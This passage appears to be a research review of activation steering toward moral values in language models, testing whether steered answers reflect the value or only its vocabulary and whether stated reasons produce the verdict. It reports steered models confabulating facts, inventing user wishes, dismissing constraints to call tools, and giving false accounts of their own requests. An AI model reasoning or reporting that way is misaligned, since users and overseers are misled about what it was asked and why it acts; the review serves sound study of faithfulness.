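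The score describes only one word. The label rate differs from it by only about one point on average, but it doesn't confirm the score independently, because both record the same choice between two names. The method also selects the units to gate by their alignment with those names, which gives it an advantage on a test based on them.

Every answer also gives the verdict before the name, and the study doesn't report whether steering changed the verdicts. A model could have scored perfectly even if it gave the same 495 verdicts at every setting.

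The researchers used a human evaluation to address the objection that they were measuring only vocabulary. Native English speakers read 100 explanations each from Llama and Vicuna and judged whether the theory named at the start matched the justification that followed. It did in 81% of Llama's explanations and 85% of Vicuna's. If steering had changed only the theory's name and not the reasons, many more explanations should have paired one theory's name with the other's reasons.

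However, the model writes the name first and then continues from it. An unsteered model that had just written "From a deontology perspective" would probably go on to mention duties too. Steering may therefore have changed only one word, and the rest may have followed from ordinary text completion. Similarly, the last-layer vector of Sinii and colleagues improved mathematics answers largely by changing how they began. If the completed sentence applied duties to the dilemma, it would still be value-faithful, but writing the name into the answer by hand would have had the same effect as steering. To check this, the researchers could have inserted the names into unsteered answers and had readers rate those too.

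The readers also saw the theory's name, which may have encouraged them to find a match, and the study doesn't report how often they agreed with each other. A stricter test would hide the name and ask readers which of two theories the reason belongs to, so that guessing would be right half the time.

A smaller test in the study uses a question that names neither theory. Llama has to choose which principle should take priority in general: A, never to violate rights or duties whatever the outcome, or B, to maximise overall welfare even if that sometimes violates a right. Over 495 randomly sampled replies, Llama chose B 73% of the time at a utilitarian weight of 70%, 35% at a weight of 40%, and never at 10%. A vector that promoted only the words "utilitarianism" and "deontology" shouldn't have this effect, so this is the study's best evidence that the method steers toward the ideas as well as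 their names. But the test repeats a single question and always labels the welfare option B, so a growing preference for that letter would give the same results. It also only measures whether Llama endorses a principle, which is easier than working out what the principle requires in a particular case.

### Choices and questionnaires

Most two-option tests share this weakness because they record what the model picks but not why. In the test by Abootorabi and colleagues, vectors with no clear relation to Schwartz's theory could score almost as well as vectors that followed it.

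Questionnaires ask the model to rate descriptions of a person, so they are even further from a judgement about a case, and unrelated words can change the ratings. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, gave language models a 21-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's values and added the name of one value, such as "universalism", to the prompt. For each item, they compared the effect of naming the relevant value with the effect of naming unrelated ones. The unrelated names tended to change the answer more, although the relevant name should have had the largest effect if the models had understood the names as intended.

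That experiment used one-word prompts on the models of the time, not activation steering, and Han and colleagues have since raised questionnaire scores substantially with steering vectors. The experiment still shows why a questionnaire score, like any other score, needs to be compared with the score that a rival value's vector produces.

The format of a question affects a model's answers even without steering. Moore and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions, using another model to classify the stance of each open-ended answer. Most models answered related questions somewhat less consistently in the open-ended format. The gap was 27% for one model and 57% for another, though Llama 2 was more consistent in the open-ended format. A model's choice between two options is therefore an imperfect guide to what it will argue in its own words.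 Similarly, the steering vectors that Han and colleagues tested changed ratings far more than free responses.

### Scoring free text

Free text can go wrong in ways that a choice between two options can't record. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models summarising conversations, news and scientific papers. The vectors targeted topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, not human values, and the main experiments don't compare the same vectors on multiple-choice questions. But the experiments do show how text can go wrong while the score for the target property rises.

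In a small Llama model, news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 without steering, on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for an optimistic emphasis raised it to 0.27, and steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Stronger steering was better by this measure, but beyond a strength of about 2, the quality of the summaries fell substantially in all the models. They first included invented facts that suited the vector, such as happy events that weren't in the article. At still higher strengths, they broke down into repeated words associated with the steered property.

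A keyword count is a poor way to tell whether a text expresses a value or only uses its vocabulary, because repeating words can raise the count. Two of the three topic measures that Braun and colleagues used are based on how many of a topic's typical words appear in the summary. In the example they show, these scores rose as steering strength increased to 2 and fell only at 5, when the text was becoming incoherent.

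The invented facts are a more serious problem for anyone measuring values. A model steered towards benevolence might make up a relative in need and argue well that the user should help her. A judge asked only how benevolent the answer is would probably score it highly, because noticing the mistake requires comparing the answer with the facts of the case. Braun and colleagues found that steering for sentiment produced more invented facts than steering for readability, which they attribute to sentiment depending more on content. Values also depend on content, so steering for them may carry a similar risk.

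In the same study, steering Qwen 32B towards toxicity made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment hardly changed their toxicity. A researcher who measured only sentiment could have mistaken the toxicity vector for a sentiment vector.

### Grading how strongly a text expresses a value

Many studies measure values in free text by asking a judge to rate how strongly the text expresses a value. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such ratings are by having several language models rate the same texts from −10 (strongly opposed to the value) to 10 (strongly supportive). The highest and lowest ratings of a text were 7.1 points apart on average, and 48% of the time the models disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value. Rewording the instructions moved a rating by 3.6 points on average.

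Their alternative asks the judge to compare texts instead of rating them. For each of 32 values, they collected up to 10,000 texts and had five models decide again and again which of two texts supports the value more strongly. They then gave each text an intensity θ that best explains all these decisions, on the assumption that

P(x ranked above y) = e^θx / (e^θx + e^θy)

Two texts with equal intensities should each win half the time. If θx is 1 higher than θy, x should win about 73% of the time. After rescaling, the texts serve as fixed points on a scale from −10 to 10.

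A judge grades a new answer by ranking it among five of these anchor texts, chosen to cover the whole scale, and repeats this with two more sets. If the judge keeps placing the answer above texts graded 3 and below texts graded 7, its intensity is between 3 and 7. With this method, the spread between models fell from 7.1 to 2.8 points, and disagreement about direction fell from 48% to 29%. When people compared pairs of texts, their choices matched the scale 85% of the time.

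This is a clear improvement in reliability, but a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. The judge decides which text supports a value more strongly, not whether the value determines the answer. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-32B is prompted to be a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, and to choose between donating to charity and keeping a luxury. It donates, and explains that its values require acting against the interests of the people it cares about. A single score covers both the generous decision and the hostile reason for it.

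Kim and colleagues also found that prompts shifted a value's intensity about as much on unrelated questions as on related ones. They take this to suggest that models often give reasons that fit the value even when the context offers little support for them. Someone who applied a value well would leave it out of answers where it is irrelevant, but doing so would not raise an intensity score.

Each value has its own scale, so a 5 for benevolence doesn't mean the same as a 5 for power. This rules out selectivity, which subtracts a change on one scale from a change on another, but not specificity, which uses only one scale.

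Most results in *VALUEFLOW* concern prompted text. Steering Qwen3-32B by adding vectors to its activations shifted some values but gave only limited control overall.

### The four invented answers under each measure

Xu and Sun's rubric is more specific than an intensity score, with up to 2 points each for standard, application and support. The next table shows how the four answers about the friend in hiding score on each measure, with Kantian duty as the target. The intensity and rubric scores are estimates of what a careful judge would give. A dash means the measure does not score that answer.

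| Measure | A: names Kant, weighs consequences | B: applies Kant without naming him | C: general moral talk | D: Kantian reasons, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the Kantian option | No | Yes | No | No |
| Value questionnaire | – | – | – | – |
| Uses of "Kant" and "duty" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label: names only one theory | – | – | – | – |
| Probability after "From a" | – | – | – | – |
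| Judge's intensity score | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Kantian standard, application, support | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Utilitarian standard, application, support | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Three of the measures can't score these answers. A questionnaire and a next-token probability describe the model regardless of what it then argues. The label rate would exclude all four answers because none contains "utilitarian", "deontological" or either theory's name. If the prompt had required one of the names, the label would depend only on that name, even if an argument like Answer A's followed it.

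The keyword count wrongly favours A, which reasons like a utilitarian, and gives B the same score as C. The two-option choice correctly identifies B, but only because the strict Kantian and the utilitarian disagree about this case. A model that refused to lie because the man might detect the lie would also pass. The choice also treats A, C and D as the same failure, although each went wrong differently.

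An intensity score would probably separate B from C but not from D, since B and D both make a strong Kantian case. The rubric separates B from D if the researcher reports its three criteria separately. D's total is 4 out of 6, which looks like the score of a fairly good Kantian answer. Xu and Sun's judge marked down an inverted Kantian argument, so it might have graded D more strictly.

The rubric can't distinguish answer C from the bare advice "Tell him she has left," because both would score zero for both theories. To detect moral talk that steering may have added, the researcher also needs to count general moral words. C has five ("moral", "honesty", "compassion", "loyalty" and "integrity"), and the bare advice has none. A real judge may also give C a higher score, as Xu and Sun's judge did for ordinary talk of honesty and harm.

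### The smallest set that separates the three effects

Two kinds of measurement, rubric scores and word counts, are enough to separate a surface effect, a category effect and value faithfulness in the text. The researcher scores every answer with two rubrics, one for the target theory and one for its rival, and separately counts the target theory's own terms and general moral terms. The dilemmas should be ones the theories disagree on, and the researcher should remove the theories' names from the answers before the judge reads them, so that a name can't earn points. Because judges can be unreliable, people should also score a sample of the answers in the same way.

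The researcher needs these scores for unsteered answers, answers steered with the target vector and answers steered with the rival's vector. The rival's vector is necessary because almost any disturbance may favour one theory, as a random vector did in Xu and Sun's experiments.

Suppose the target is again Kantian duty. If steering has only a surface effect like that in Answer A, words such as "duty" become more frequent but the rubric scores do not change. If it has a category effect, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produce much the same change, whether they raise the rubric scores or only the number of general moral words. If it makes the text faithful to Kantian duty, scores on all three Kantian criteria rise, and clearly more under the Kantian vector than under the utilitarian one. In that case, the word "duty" may appear more often, less often or not at all.

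## Whether the stated reasons produce the steered answer

An answer can pass every check on its text and still be a rationalisation. A good judge would give full marks to Answer B, the Kantian refusal to lie about the friend in hiding, even if the steering vector had determined the refusal before the model wrote any argument.

The steering vector can affect the model's answer through the written reasons or directly. If it acts directly, deleting the reasons would not change the answer. A reader who found a flaw in those reasons would not have found what is wrong with the answer, and could not use them to predict the model's next answer.

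Steering could change the stated reasons, which then change the answer, or it could change both separately. Reasons and answers could agree in either case, so checking for agreement doesn't show which happened. Kang and colleagues found that thoughts and answers matched about as often with steering as without it, which fits either explanation. So does the result in *Persona Vectors in Games*, where the justifications changed along with the gifts of money. Under strong steering towards altruism, the word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per response in the Dictator Game, compared with 0.02 times without steering. Under equally strong steering away from altruism, "utility" rose from 0.2 to 1.5 uses per response.

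### Answers that exist before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests whether models settle on an answer before they write a chain of thought. It uses five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

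They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began and averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". They used the difference between the two averages, w, as both a probe and a steering vector. To test the probe, they scored new questions by how closely their activations pointed along w. The AUC is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

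They also replaced the reasoning behind the model's correct answers with either an ellipsis or similar reasoning that implied the wrong answer. The table gives the range over the five models.

| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
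| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, which is also the task where reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B got 65% of those questions right without a chain of thought and 90% with one. It makes sense that the probe has more trouble predicting an answer the model still has to work out.

The last two columns measure different things. On anachronisms, the models usually reached the answer without needing their reasoning, but they often abandoned it when given bad reasoning. A model can therefore have an answer before it reasons and still change it afterwards.

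Cox and colleagues tested whether w influences the answer as well as predicting it by adding αw at every token after the prompt, always pushing towards the wrong answer. They compared this with adding random vectors of the same length, orthogonal to w. Strong random vectors flipped about half the answers, as expected if the model had started guessing. Steering along w flipped more answers in every model and task, and the difference was largest in the bigger models, where random vectors flipped fewer answers.

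GPT-5-mini then sorted the reasoning behind the flipped answers by whether its premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In a sports question about Lionel Messi, the unsteered model began from a true premise and answered correctly. When steered towards "yes", the model confabulated a premise that supports the new answer, writing that Messi is a basketball player. In a case of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

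Hallucination was the most common outcome. Of 200 classifications that Cox and colleagues drew at random to check the judge, 108 were hallucination, 47 confabulation and 40 non-entailment. The other five were "sound", which must be mistakes, since the answers were wrong. Much of the steering therefore damaged the reasoning instead of redirecting it, and the share of hallucinations tended to grow with steering strength. When the same judge classified the 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

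Cox and colleagues take the non-entailment cases as evidence that steering can change an answer without going through the written reasons. But they acknowledge that the vector may have directly made the chosen option's letter more likely, since it was still active when the model wrote that letter. The Messi case is ambiguous too. The model may have generated a false premise to fit an answer it already had, or the vector may have produced the false premise, which then led to the answer.

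Cox and colleagues also tried one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before it answers. Its answers were much harder to predict in advance, except on anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly more of them than random vectors did. They suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write. Results from one model can't establish that, and another study had more success steering reasoning models.

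### Steering the decision to use a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search function. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests and lists of available tools from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. A probe predicted the decision before the model wrote its first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks.

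The steering vector was the average difference in activations at that point between cases where the model went on to call a tool and cases where it didn't. The researchers added it while the model processed the prompt and throughout its response. The table shows how many of 100 decisions flipped at each of three steering strengths.

| Model and benchmark | Strengths | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
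|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 26, 49 | 16, 38, 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6, 12, 26 | 11, 32, 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 9, 11 | 3, 13, 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9, 27, 58 | 29, 52, 79 |

In a control test, a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so a disturbance of that size isn't enough on its own to flip them. But testing one unrelated vector doesn't show that only the tool-call direction would work.

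Qwen was harder to steer with its reasoning turned off. At the highest strength on When2Call, suppressed calls fell from 49 to 18 and induced calls from 62 to 29. Some of the effect seems to pass through the reasoning, since turning it off should have made little difference if the vector acted only on the decision itself. However, the vector also has more tokens to act on when the model writes at length.

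Two LLM judges, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the unsteered one and put it into one of six categories:

- **Seamless divergence**: the response argues fluently for a different action.
- **Confabulated support**: it invents facts, default settings or wishes of the user.
- **Constraint override**: it notices an obstacle and then dismisses it on weak grounds.
- **Inflated deliberation**: it hedges and re-evaluates far more.
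- **Decision instability**: it argues one way and then the other.
- **No meaningful difference**: only the surface differs.

Adding up both models and both benchmarks gives the following counts for flipped decisions on which the judges agreed.

| | Calls induced | Calls suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated support | 108 | 4 |
| Constraint override | 48 | 0 |
| Decision instability | 4 | 32 |
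| Inflated deliberation | 0 | 29 |
| Seamless divergence | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

In one example, a user asks Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model replies that it can't play music. When steered towards making a tool call, it writes that the tool only adjusts volume, then concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100.

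The two columns probably differ because different reasons are available in each. When a tool doesn't fit the request, the model can justify calling it only by inventing something or ignoring an obstacle, but there is usually some real reason not to make a call. Another user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the unsteered model searches for one straight away. The steered model generates reasoning about whether the tool needs a state as well as a city, then a request for more details. Nothing in that reasoning is false, but steering gives the concern far more weight, and we would expect steering a value to do the same to a moral consideration.

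Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought often rationalises a flip. However, the judges knew that steering had occurred and in which direction, which may have made them more likely to find rationalisation.

### A false belief about the request

Both of those studies kept applying the steering vector while the model wrote its answer. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, altered the activations only while the model processed the prompt. The prompt asked for a haiku on one topic, and the alteration represented a different topic.

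Ou tested six reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on eight pairs of topics. When asked to repeat the request word for word, the models named the injected topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. Four of the models produced haikus clear enough to score, and 99% of those haikus were about the injected topic. Even with a warning that named the true topic, only 3% of the haikus kept to that topic alone.

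After a warning, the models' chains of thought sometimes included a made-up history to explain the conflict between the prompt and the injected topic. In one case, the prompt asked for a haiku about a quark and the injected topic was an antibiotic. The chain of thought said that the user had first asked about a quark and then corrected themselves, but the user had made no correction. When the warning named the true topic, 46% of the chains of thought from the model Ou examined most closely contained such a story.

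This failure differs from the ones above. The reasoning about antibiotics probably did lead to the haiku about antibiotics, but the model's account of why it is writing about antibiotics in the first place is false. A value-steered model might similarly explain that the user wants an answer based on duty when no one asked for one. This is a reasonable worry because Xu and Sun found that framework vectors carry something like a request to apply a framework.

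Ordinary steering did not reproduce the effect. Ou built a contrast vector for each topic and added it during generation, at several layers and strengths. At low strengths, the model kept to the true topic. Its account of the request changed only at strengths where the text had already broken down into repetition. Most researchers who steer values use this ordinary method, so the experiment shows that altered activations can change a model's account of itself but provides little evidence of how often value steering does so. The effect was also weak in a model without reasoning training.

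### From checkable answers to dilemmas

The researchers could recognise rationalisation in these experiments largely because they knew the right answers, such as that Messi doesn't play basketball and that changing the volume doesn't play a song. In the classification by Cox and colleagues, reasoning that reaches a wrong answer can never count as sound, because true premises and a valid argument would have led to the right one.

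Dilemmas don't offer this protection. Suppose steering moves a model from advising a lie to advising against it. Every premise in the new answer may be true, and the conclusion may follow from Kant's standard. Even if the model composed the argument to fit a verdict that was already fixed, the classification would put its answer in the "sound reasoning" cell, along with answers in which the model really applied the standard. The classification would catch rationalisations that contain errors, such as an invented fact or the contradiction in Answer D, but it would miss those without errors.

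Steering a value should change the reasons the model gives as well as its wording. Both defenders and sceptics of value steering therefore predict new reasons together with a new verdict.

Confabulation can be hard to tell apart from sincere reasoning. Cox and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B whether "telling on people" is appropriate. Without steering, the model answered no. When steered towards "yes", it described telling on people as whistleblowing that protects others and maintains integrity. The judge classed this as confabulation because telling on someone usually concerns minor matters, while whistleblowing concerns serious wrongdoing. But a person who valued accountability highly might sincerely describe it the same way.

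A model's stated reasons can be accurate even if its answer was settled before it wrote them. The considerations might determine the answer while the model processes the prompt, and the model might then write those considerations down. A probe that predicts the answer in advance can't distinguish this from rationalisation, because it detects which answer the model will give and not how the model arrived at it.

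The vectors also differ. Cox and colleagues built theirs from the answers "yes" and "no", so it was bound to encode a verdict. A value vector comes from examples of a value, so it might instead change the answer by changing the reasons. But it may also encode a verdict if the examples expressing the value mostly support proposals, as they seem to in Abootorabi and colleagues' data.

The social questions are the closest of the four tasks to value steering, and their results support the sceptic's view. The probe predicted the answers almost perfectly, and removing the reasoning changed at most 2% of them. However, these were short questions about everyday conduct, such as "keeping things clean", which a model hardly needs to deliberate over. A dilemma in which two duties conflict may be more like a logic problem.

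*MoReBench* (2025) provides some evidence on harder cases, though without steering. For 30 of them, experts wrote separate arguments for both possible actions. The researchers replaced the model's own reasoning with these arguments, sometimes supporting the action it had chosen and sometimes opposing it. This could change the action, and they judged the chain of thought to be "moderately faithful" in this setting. It is encouraging that moral reasons can change a model's decision, but a model that follows an argument it is given may not have needed its own, as the anachronism results show.

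Fluent moral reasoning is weak evidence that the stated reasons produced the answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) argues that highly principled moral language may come from alignment training rather than from underlying beliefs. If models write this way almost regardless of how they decide, a steering vector needs to change very little to make a verdict sound well founded.

### Whether one standard lasts through the reasoning

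If a model really works from Kant's standard, we might expect it to keep to that standard from the first step of its reasoning to the last. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, measure this with a framework drift rate. They asked models to reason about a moral case in four steps, and a separate language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step. With n steps, and with f_t for the theory that received the most points at step t,

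drift rate = (number of steps where f_t ≠ f_t+1) / (n − 1)

Suppose a model reasons in four steps, appealing first to duty, then to character, and then to welfare in the last two. The theory changes at two of the three transitions, so the drift rate is 2/3.

The average drift rate was 0.577 in GPT-5, 0.567 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.554 in Qwen2.5-72B. Only about one response in six kept the same leading theory throughout. The method may exaggerate this drift. The instructions for the third step were to evaluate the case from multiple perspectives, which encourages a change. The leading theory in a step also most often received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in scores can count as a switch.

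Drift isn't always a fault. In a smaller experiment with six OpenAI models, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.4% when Huang and colleagues combined the step-by-step format with an instruction to use a single theory. A model that no one has asked to be Kantian may do well to consider welfare too, but if a model has been steered towards Kantian duty, a switch to welfare in the third step would be a failure of the steering.

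The drift rate helps test value faithfulness over a whole argument, but it can't detect rationalisation. A model's verdict could be determined before it writes its reasons, and the drift rate would still be zero if it then wrote four consistently Kantian steps.

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce drift by steering. They built vectors from the difference between responses that kept to one theory and responses that drifted. In one experiment, they added such a vector to stored activations and used a probe to estimate which theories the altered activations represented. At the best layers, estimated drift fell by 6.7% in Llama and 8.9% in Qwen. No model generated text in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds. They also note that the estimates are noisy, because each layer had only 30 responses.

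In another experiment, the researchers steered both models while the models generated text. They then compared accuracy on cases where the model had originally kept to one theory with accuracy on cases where it had drifted. Without steering, accuracy was higher on the consistent cases by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. With steering, the gap grew to 4.0 points in Qwen, but in Llama accuracy on the consistent cases was 0.2 points lower. Even these changes are uncertain, because the steered runs used compressed versions of the models and the unsteered runs didn't. The results don't show that steering can hold a model to one theory in the text it writes.

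### Testing the reasons and the vector separately

To find out whether a value vector changes the answer directly or through the stated reasons, researchers could steer only the reasoning or only the answer. The model would have to give its reasons before its answer.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closest to this, though it studies choices about risk instead of moral values. The researchers steered Qwen3-4B either throughout its response or only while it was reasoning. The effects on its choices were broadly similar in several tasks, so the researchers infer that much of the influence passes through the reasoning.

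This inference is incomplete because the model can still draw on its activations at the reasoning tokens when it writes the answer, and these contain the effects of the vector. The vector could therefore influence the answer other than through the words, even after the researchers had switched it off. They could rule this out by giving the model the reasoning as plain text in a fresh run, so that only the words carry over.

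The experiment also needs a condition that steers the model only while it processes the prompt. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a vector for autonomy, the tendency to act without first asking the user. The vector made the model ask less and act more when applied only during prompt processing, but had no significant effect when applied only while the model wrote. This result may not extend to value vectors in ordinary transformers, because autonomy isn't a moral value and the model has recurrent layers, which may carry an early decision forward in a way that ordinary transformers don't. But if value vectors do behave this way, steering the reasoning alone might have no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the reasoning doesn't matter.

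A better design uses two runs. The first produces the reasoning, and the second is given the dilemma and that reasoning and produces a verdict. Steering is turned on or off separately in each run, which gives four combinations. Before the second run, the researcher should delete any statement of the verdict from the reasoning, as Cox and colleagues did when they wrote their misleading versions. The invented figures below show how often two models refuse to lie.

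| Source of the reasoning | Steering in the second run | Model 1 refuses | Model 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered run | Off | 20% | 20% |
| Steered run | Off | 65% | 25% |
| Unsteered run | On | 25% | 65% |
| Steered run | On | 70% | 70% |

An ordinary steering experiment compares only the first and last rows, which are identical for the two models. The models differ in the middle rows. In Model 1, the steered reasoning produces most of the change without the vector. In Model 2, the vector produces most of the change despite reasoning that was generated without it.

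Even Model 1 might be rationalising. It could have fixed its verdict early and then composed an argument good enough to lead a fresh run to the same verdict. So the researcher should also run two tests with the steering on, one with the reasoning removed and one with it replaced by an argument for the opposite verdict. If the steered model still refuses to lie when the reasoning is removed, it didn't need the reasons. If it still refuses after a good argument for lying, the reasons probably have little influence. Both tests are necessary because an answer may stay the same in one and change in the other, as the anachronism answers did.

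A more precise version would change one sentence at a time. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* provides a good example, using a task with known rules. The researchers trained a model to write down the current state of a system after each of a series of moves. They then altered the model's internal representation of one written state, leaving the visible text unchanged. In the two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the next move was different, the result changed accordingly. The model was therefore using the written state in its calculation.

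The same study shows why a matching answer isn't enough. In one version of the task, an ordinary steering vector produced the target next state in 64% of new cases. It did so mostly by altering something other than the part of the activations that represented the state, which contained no more than 13% of the vector's squared length.

For a moral case, the researcher could leave the dilemma unchanged and edit a fact in the model's written reasoning. The edit could keep the Kantian premise but change "this requires a lie" to "this requires only silence". If the stated reasons produce the verdict, it should change from forbidden to permitted.

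Steering might also affect how much a model relies on its reasoning. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) distinguishes steps in mathematical reasoning that influence the answer from steps that don't, and builds a steering vector from the difference. Adding this vector to a step with an error could make the model follow the error to a wrong answer. A value vector might happen to point partly in the same direction, so the researcher should repeat the whole test with a rival value's vector.

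The techniques for this test already exist. For example, *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) builds and applies separate vectors for the reasoning and the answer in quantitative problems. But Cox and colleagues leave steering only the reasoning to future work, and no published study appears to have run either part of the test on a steered human value.

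## Whether the change holds in decisions, new situations and at higher strengths

If a value governs a steered model's reasoning, steering should change the model's choices where values conflict, the change should survive new wording and new cases, and unrelated abilities should stay as they were. Similarly, someone who comes to care more about achievement will sometimes take a job abroad even if it means leaving relatives who rely on them. They will make the same choice if the question is reworded, and they won't get worse at unrelated subjects such as chemistry. We can expect the same of a model even without knowing whether its stated reasons produce its answers.

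### Advice when values conflict

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to make a model's advice reflect a particular person's values. They used Schwartz's nineteen values and, from a survey of 959 people in the United States, chose 152 value profiles that were as different from one another as possible. Language models wrote 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict.

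For each scenario, a language model rated how relevant each value was as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers multiplied this rating by how much the person cares about the value compared with their own average, and the two values with the highest products became the targets. Suppose independence is central to a scenario (1) and the person scores 0.8 on it, while tradition is partly relevant (0.5) and the person scores 1.2 on it. The products are 0.8 and 0.6, so independence ranks higher, although the person cares more about tradition in general.

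Each scenario had two short answers, one for each side of the conflict. The steering vector for a value came from comparing answers that strongly express it with the opposing answers to the same scenarios. Unusually, the comparison text supports a rival value instead of being neutral, and the rival value changes from scenario to scenario. This should remove much of the shared component that Xu and Sun found in their vectors. But the opposing answers also recommend different actions, so a vector may partly represent a preference for one kind of action, such as taking a chance.

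Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared steering with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. They trained one adapter for each value to make the model prefer answers that express that value. They also tried a prompt that named the two target values and the relevant values that the person cares less about.

GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, with instructions to ignore any mention of a value's name. The profile match is the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's priorities, counting only the values relevant to the scenario. GPT-4o rated how well each answer's reasons supported its recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

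| Condition | Match, Llama | Logic, Llama | Match, Qwen | Logic, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.07 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 | 0.34 | 3.24 |
| Adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 | 0.25 | 3.98 |
| Prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 | 0.54 | 3.49 |
| Steering and prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 | 0.54 | 2.74 |
| Adapters and prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 | 0.59 | 3.30 |

Steering raised the match by 0.2 or more in both models, on scenarios that the researchers had not used to build the vectors or choose the settings. A category effect doesn't easily explain this. A rise shared by all values would leave their ranking unchanged, and people with different profiles received different vectors for the same scenario. If those vectors were interchangeable, all 152 people would get much the same advice, which would be unlikely to suit such different profiles. The researchers could have tested this directly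 by steering each person's advice with someone else's vectors and checking that the match fell, but they report no such test.

Neither steering nor adapters performed clearly better overall. Adapters matched the profiles slightly better than steering in Llama and clearly worse in Qwen, but their answers were more logical in both models. The adapters also trained on longer versions of the answers than steering used.

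The profile match describes the values a text expresses, not the choice it recommends, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't report how often steering changed the recommendation. In one example where it did, someone has won a funded six-month residency to produce a series about street vendors, but also coordinates medicine deliveries for three elderly neighbours and helps a sister with newborn twins. Llama advises this person to stay when its response isn't personalised, but to go when it is steered towards achievement and self-direction.

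The steered answer handles the conflict badly, though. It never mentions the neighbours or the twins, and it covers career growth but not the independence the user longs for. It also suggests that taking the residency would let the user return later to the "residency market" with better credentials. The adapter's answer makes the same recommendation but acknowledges the user's commitments. Someone who puts achievement first would still see what other people would lose, so this example shows a changed decision but little sign that the model weighed the two values.

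Steering also worked better for some people than for others. In Qwen, the match under steering was highest for people who valued tolerance most (0.49) and lowest for those who valued dominance most (0.17). Compared with the unpersonalised model, steering improved the match by 0.36 for the tolerance group and 0.21 for the dominance group. The prompt improved it almost equally for both, by 0.48 and 0.49. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models express cautious and caring values more readily because their training favours such values. If so, steering works least well for people whose values differ most from the model's usual advice.

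No people rated the steered answers. In a separate check, 51 readers rated the target values only slightly higher in prompted answers than in unpersonalised ones (4.62 versus 4.44 on a six-point scale). The prompt had nearly tripled Llama's profile match, so a large gain on that measure can correspond to a difference readers barely notice.

### A decision and the facts it depends on

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) measured decisions directly in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. Each of their dilemmas offers a choice between keeping a moral rule, such as "do not kill", and breaking it. They rewrote the dilemmas to state the good that breaking the rule would do, to describe someone's suffering vividly, or to replace a stranger with a relative or friend, as when the hostages in one dilemma become your family. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more willing to break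 the rule after such changes.

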